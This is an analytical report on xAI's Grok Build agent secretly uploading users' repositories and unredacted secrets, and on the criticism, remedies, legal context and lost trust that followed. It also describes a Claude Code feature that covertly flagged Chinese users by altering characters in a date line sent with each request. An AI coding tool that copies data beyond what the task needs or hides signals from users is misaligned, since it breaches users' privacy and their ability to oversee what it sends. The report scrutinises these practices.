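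Anthropic has not intentionally published Claude Code's source, but in March 2026 a packaging mistake put about 500,000 lines of it into a public release, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The leaked code contained dozens of flags for features that Anthropic had not yet launched. Dormant code behind a flag is evidently common in these tools and is not suspicious in itself. xAI's flag was worrying because the code behind it had already uploaded users' repositories.

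The Stochastic Parrot also searched one version of Grok Build's public code and found no mention of git bundles or `disable_codebase_upload`. As with the session uploads, xAI may have removed the feature or just left it out of the public copy. Someone could check by trying to force an upload in the current official program, as wetlink did with the old one.

### Have rivals kept their users' trust?

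Gergely writes that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode "have never violated user trust this way". In the best-documented case against a rival in 2026, Claude Code was secretly marking some users' requests.

According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, the feature had been in the program since version 2.1.91, released on April 2. It checked whether people using a proxy were in China, were connecting through a Chinese address or had links to a Chinese AI lab. The security company Malwarebytes says Claude Code passed on the result by making tiny changes to the characters in a line giving today's date, which is included in each request to the model. The changes depended on the computer's time zone and the address it was connecting to. The line still looked normal to a reader, but Anthropic's servers could decode it. After the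 discovery caused an outcry, Anthropic began removing the feature.

This was a breach of trust that had gone on for about three months, but it was much smaller than xAI's. The Chinese blogger 数字生命卡兹克, who had written about the marker before testing Grok Build, noted that the marker took no code, files or keys. The blogger compared it to a label secretly stuck on your takeaway order, and Grok Build's uploads to someone copying your house key and your neighbour's.

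Gergely's remark is therefore fair if "this way" means secretly copying people's repositories, which nobody appears to have caught a major rival doing. It would be too generous to those rivals if it means their users have had nothing to complain about. The traffic tests that cleared Claude Code wouldn't have revealed the marker, because they searched for the user's files, and the marker was a few altered characters in a request the program had to send anyway.

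## How did users and commentators judge the response?

Most commentators who judged xAI's response in July were critical, including at least one admirer of Musk. They objected mainly to what xAI said, and some of them credited the company for acting quickly. As of early December 2026, no lawsuit or regulatory inquiry over the uploads appears to have become public.

Nearly all of these verdicts date from the first week, so the critics were judging the posts on X and the release of the source code, before later changes such as the consent screen. Gergely, who writes the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter for software engineers and their managers, published the longest verdict in mid-July and republished it for free about four weeks later.

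### Did xAI offer the right remedy?

cereblab had complained that xAI was recommending /privacy, when it was the server-side flag that had stopped the uploads. In remarks that CBINEWS published in Chinese, cereblab also said what xAI should have done instead. The right default was off, so that developers wouldn't have to opt out to keep their code off someone else's servers.

In xAI's defence, worried users had a good reason to type /privacy that Monday, because it was the only control that came with an offer to delete stored code, which the flag couldn't do. But xAI didn't mention the flag, so users could easily have concluded that /privacy had stopped the uploads.

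xAI says it has since stopped keeping coding data without the user's agreement, which would meet the demand for a safer default. But cereblab also asked for code to stay on the developer's machine. The flag achieved that for the accounts people tested, and xAI has not publicly promised to leave it that way.

The old default can also be defended, because software companies often collect more data from people who test unfinished products, and xAI's statement of July 15 placed the default "in the early beta". But testers usually know about the collection, and xAI doesn't appear to have told its testers, the first of whom were paying $300 a month, that it was copying their repositories.

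In *xAI*, a post on the software vendor Locai's blog, Ward (2026) was more troubled by the "Improve the model" switch than by the upload itself. Ward argued that any reasonable developer would assume the switch controlled data collection, and that xAI never explained otherwise where users would find it.

However, the switch's name is accurate, and renaming it wouldn't have helped much, because users would still have had no visible switch for the uploads. It would be fairer to criticize xAI for not providing one.

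### Was the first statement condescending?

Gergely called xAI's July 13 statement condescending. xAI had responded to people who had just learned of a hidden upload by telling them about a command they could have used. Gergely also thought Musk's request to keep some data came close to trolling angry users.

Tone is partly a matter of taste, and the statement did give users a step they could take immediately. It would have read very differently if it had first confirmed that Grok Build had been uploading repositories and that the uploads were now off. Both facts were already public, so xAI would have conceded little by admitting them.

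Gergely also inferred that xAI mentioned customers with zero data retention (ZDR) because it was afraid of losing contracts with large companies, and that it backtracked only because it had been caught. The claim about backtracking is hard to dispute, since xAI announced no changes until after cereblab had published. The claim about contracts is a guess. Large companies had a lot of valuable code at stake and were probably asking xAI about it, so it would have made sense to reassure them early whatever the motive.

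One of Gergely's criticisms is mistaken. In the newsletter, Gergely repeatedly faults xAI for sending .env files unencrypted, and adds that xAI probably stored them that way. Grok Build encrypted its traffic, which is why cereblab needed a proxy to read it, and Google's cloud storage encrypts files by default. cereblab had complained that the secrets were *unredacted*. Encryption protects a file from outsiders, but xAI could still read the secrets unless Grok Build removed them before sending the file.

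### Was it really for debugging?

Wes Eklund, the AWS engineer who had tracked the uploads, made the friendliest criticism. In a post to Musk that Gergely quotes, Eklund claimed to be a "huge fan" and accepted that xAI needed some trace data to improve the product. But Eklund objected that xAI seemed to be collecting entire repositories, including sensitive information, which went far beyond traces.

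This is harder for xAI to answer than Gergely's claim that the extra data was useless for debugging. Even if a full copy of a project would help an engineer, xAI could have asked for one when something went wrong, just as Claude Code prompts users for permission before sharing a session with Anthropic.

Eklund also guessed that xAI's bucket must hold "petabytes" of users' code. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, or ten million uploads at an assumed average of 100 MB each. The log on wetlink's machine listed 339 queued uploads, so about 30,000 users as active as wetlink would have uploaded a petabyte. However, xAI's system checked for files it already had, which could have greatly reduced the total. The guess isn't absurd, but xAI has published no figure to test it against.

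On Slashdot, one commenter said that code ends up with AI companies anyway. Another replied that people know the text they type goes to a server, but that this is no reason to copy the rest of the computer. The reply seems right, because developers who use a cloud agent have agreed to send it what it needs for the task, and cereblab's test prompt needed no files.

### Carelessness or bad faith?

Gergely called it malicious not to tell developers about the uploads, but the newsletter ends with a guess that engineers wanted easier debugging, which sounds more like carelessness. A user called DovieW asked below cereblab's analysis whether the entire thing had to be a mistake.

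xAI clearly built the upload system on purpose. It is less clear why the company didn't tell users. The engineers may have assumed that the general privacy policy covered it, or somebody may have decided that users would object. The published evidence doesn't distinguish between these.

Gergely asked whether anyone on the team had warned that developers would find the upload unacceptable. Version 0.2.93 already had an off switch, but this is only weak evidence that someone had, since xAI could have added it for a customer who objected or for testing.

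### Would xAI keep its word on deletion?

Many people doubted Musk's promise to delete the data. Axios listed among its open questions how customers could independently verify the deletion, and xAI doesn't appear to have offered them a way.

One Slashdot commenter compared Musk's promise to "the cheque is in the mail", and privacy settings to the toy steering wheels children play with in the back of a car. Another predicted that xAI would keep taking data, but more quietly, and summed up the company's message as "sorry we did it so obviously you noticed".

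These comments illustrate the mood but are poor evidence of what most users thought. The thread has only a few dozen comments, and many are about Musk's time running DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, not Grok Build. Some commenters would probably have distrusted any promise from Musk.

Nobody outside xAI can prove the doubters wrong about the old data. The prediction that xAI will collect data more quietly is weaker, because cereblab caught the uploads with a free tool and an ordinary Mac, and anyone can repeat the test. xAI would be taking a large risk if it resumed the uploads now that researchers know where to look, though that risk will deter it only if people keep checking.

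### What people welcomed

Gergely, the harshest critic, called the early response "amateur hour" but saw "some impressive execution" in the final 24 hours. Gergely blamed the faults in the published code on the order to release it as soon as possible. CyberInsider criticised xAI for not saying what it had collected, but judged that deleting the data and opening the source code would improve transparency.

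Willison thought the release was probably an attempt to regain users' trust, and explored the code with obvious interest. The code includes a tool that draws diagrams inside the terminal and versions of tools from rival agents, so the release was useful to developers for reasons unrelated to privacy.

There is a reasonable case for judging xAI kindly. The company announced all its main changes within about three days of the findings, and users benefit from those changes even if xAI acted only because it had been caught. Publishing the code also made the tool easier to inspect, and xAI can't take back the copies others have made.

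The release attracted attention. SpaceXAI's GitHub page shows about 26,700 stars and 5,000 forks for Grok Build, its third most starred project there. A star is a bookmark and a fork is a copy, so neither number measures how many people use the tool or trust xAI. Some people copied the code because they did not trust xAI. A user commenting below cereblab's analysis recommended the modified version gork-build, comparing it to VSCodium, a community edition of Microsoft's code editor without Microsoft's tracking.

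### How long would trust take to return?

Gergely expected xAI to need years without another security incident to recover. In the meantime, according to the newsletter, xAI would have to offer developers very high usage limits and charge companies far less than OpenAI and Anthropic do. Gergely thought the company had damaged its prospects with large customers to save a few hours on security reviews, but that it had enough money to recover.

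The prediction about prices is hard to test because, by Gergely's own account, Grok 4.5 already cost 60–70% less than comparable models when it came out, days before the disclosure. If xAI's prices stay low, the reason could be lost trust or the same strategy as before. The July 15 reset of usage limits fits the prediction about limits, but a single reset does not raise the limits themselves.

Gergely's standard also leaves out faster checks. A clean record over several years would be reassuring, but a company can have one because nobody looked for problems. Users would have better grounds for trust much sooner if outsiders could match the official program to the published code, or if an auditor checked the deletion.

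### The OECD's incident entry

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a public monitor of problems involving AI. The OECD's *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories and Secrets* classes the uploads as an "AI incident". The OECD uses that term for events that have already caused harm, and "hazard" for events that could lead to harm.

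The OECD entry carries little authority because an AI system wrote the summary and the reasons for the classification, and the OECD states that the information doesn't represent its official views or those of its members. According to the summary, xAI violated privacy and intellectual property rights, and the incident was partly due to a malfunction. No court or regulator appears to have found such violations, and the upload system worked as xAI had built it to.

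An entry in the OECD monitor is a sign that the uploads got enough press coverage to be listed. It doesn't open an investigation, and the OECD can't fine a company.

### Lawsuits and regulators

Searches for legal action over Grok Build turn up only cases about other matters. The closest is a privacy class action that Austin Skaggs filed against xAI in a California federal court, according to Top Class Actions (2026). Skaggs alleges that grok.com, the chatbot's website, shared users' queries with Google, Meta and TikTok through tracking technology. The complaint is dated May 14, the day Grok Build launched, so it can't be a reaction to cereblab's July findings.

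Most of the other cases concern images or books:

- In February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into X's Irish company over sexualised images that people had apparently made with Grok and published on X.
- In November, two Democratic state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over such images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).
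- Two publishers and a group of authors allege that the companies behind Grok pirated their books to train it. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* covers their three lawsuits.

SpaceX has also set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs. MLex links the legal costs in the company's first quarterly report to disputes over privacy, sexualised deepfakes and intellectual property. The money is unlikely to be for Grok Build claims. SpaceX published the report in August, so it presumably covers the quarter that ended in June, before anyone outside the company was known to have found the uploads.

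The lack of a public case doesn't mean that regulators have cleared xAI. Less than five months had passed by early December, and regulators often don't announce the complaints they receive or the inquiries they make, so there could be a complaint about Grok Build that isn't public.

A European regulator would probably have grounds to investigate. Every commit in a Git history records its author's name and email address, so the repositories contained personal data even where the code itself did not. On a shared project, that includes data about colleagues who may never have used Grok Build or agreed to anything. Consumer-protection authorities might be more interested in xAI's advertising claim, quoted by TNW, that it transmitted nothing from the codebase.

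Private lawsuits look harder. Users would have to show that Grok Build uploaded their code and, in American federal courts, that this caused them a concrete injury. A user whose leaked key had been used by a thief would have a much better case than one whose code was stored but never read. No such theft has been confirmed. Companies may also prefer to stay quiet, because a developer who ran Grok Build on a client's code may have broken a promise of confidentiality.

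### Did xAI lose customers?

Gergely thought the handling of secrets alone was "reason enough for any sensible company to ban" the tool. TNW wrote in its report on the uploads that a quarter of European firms had banned Grok, but this figure can't be used to estimate how many companies banned Grok Build because of the uploads. It is for Grok as a whole and comes straight after a sentence about earlier privacy problems at X. TNW also published it within days of the findings, too early for a survey to have measured the reaction.

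xAI evidently didn't think the affair had ruined the name. It has since given the name to its app builder and to Cursor. Cursor already had many users of its own, so future figures for "Grok Build" could rise sharply even if developers had abandoned the terminal tool. Only separate figures for the terminal tool would show whether they came back.
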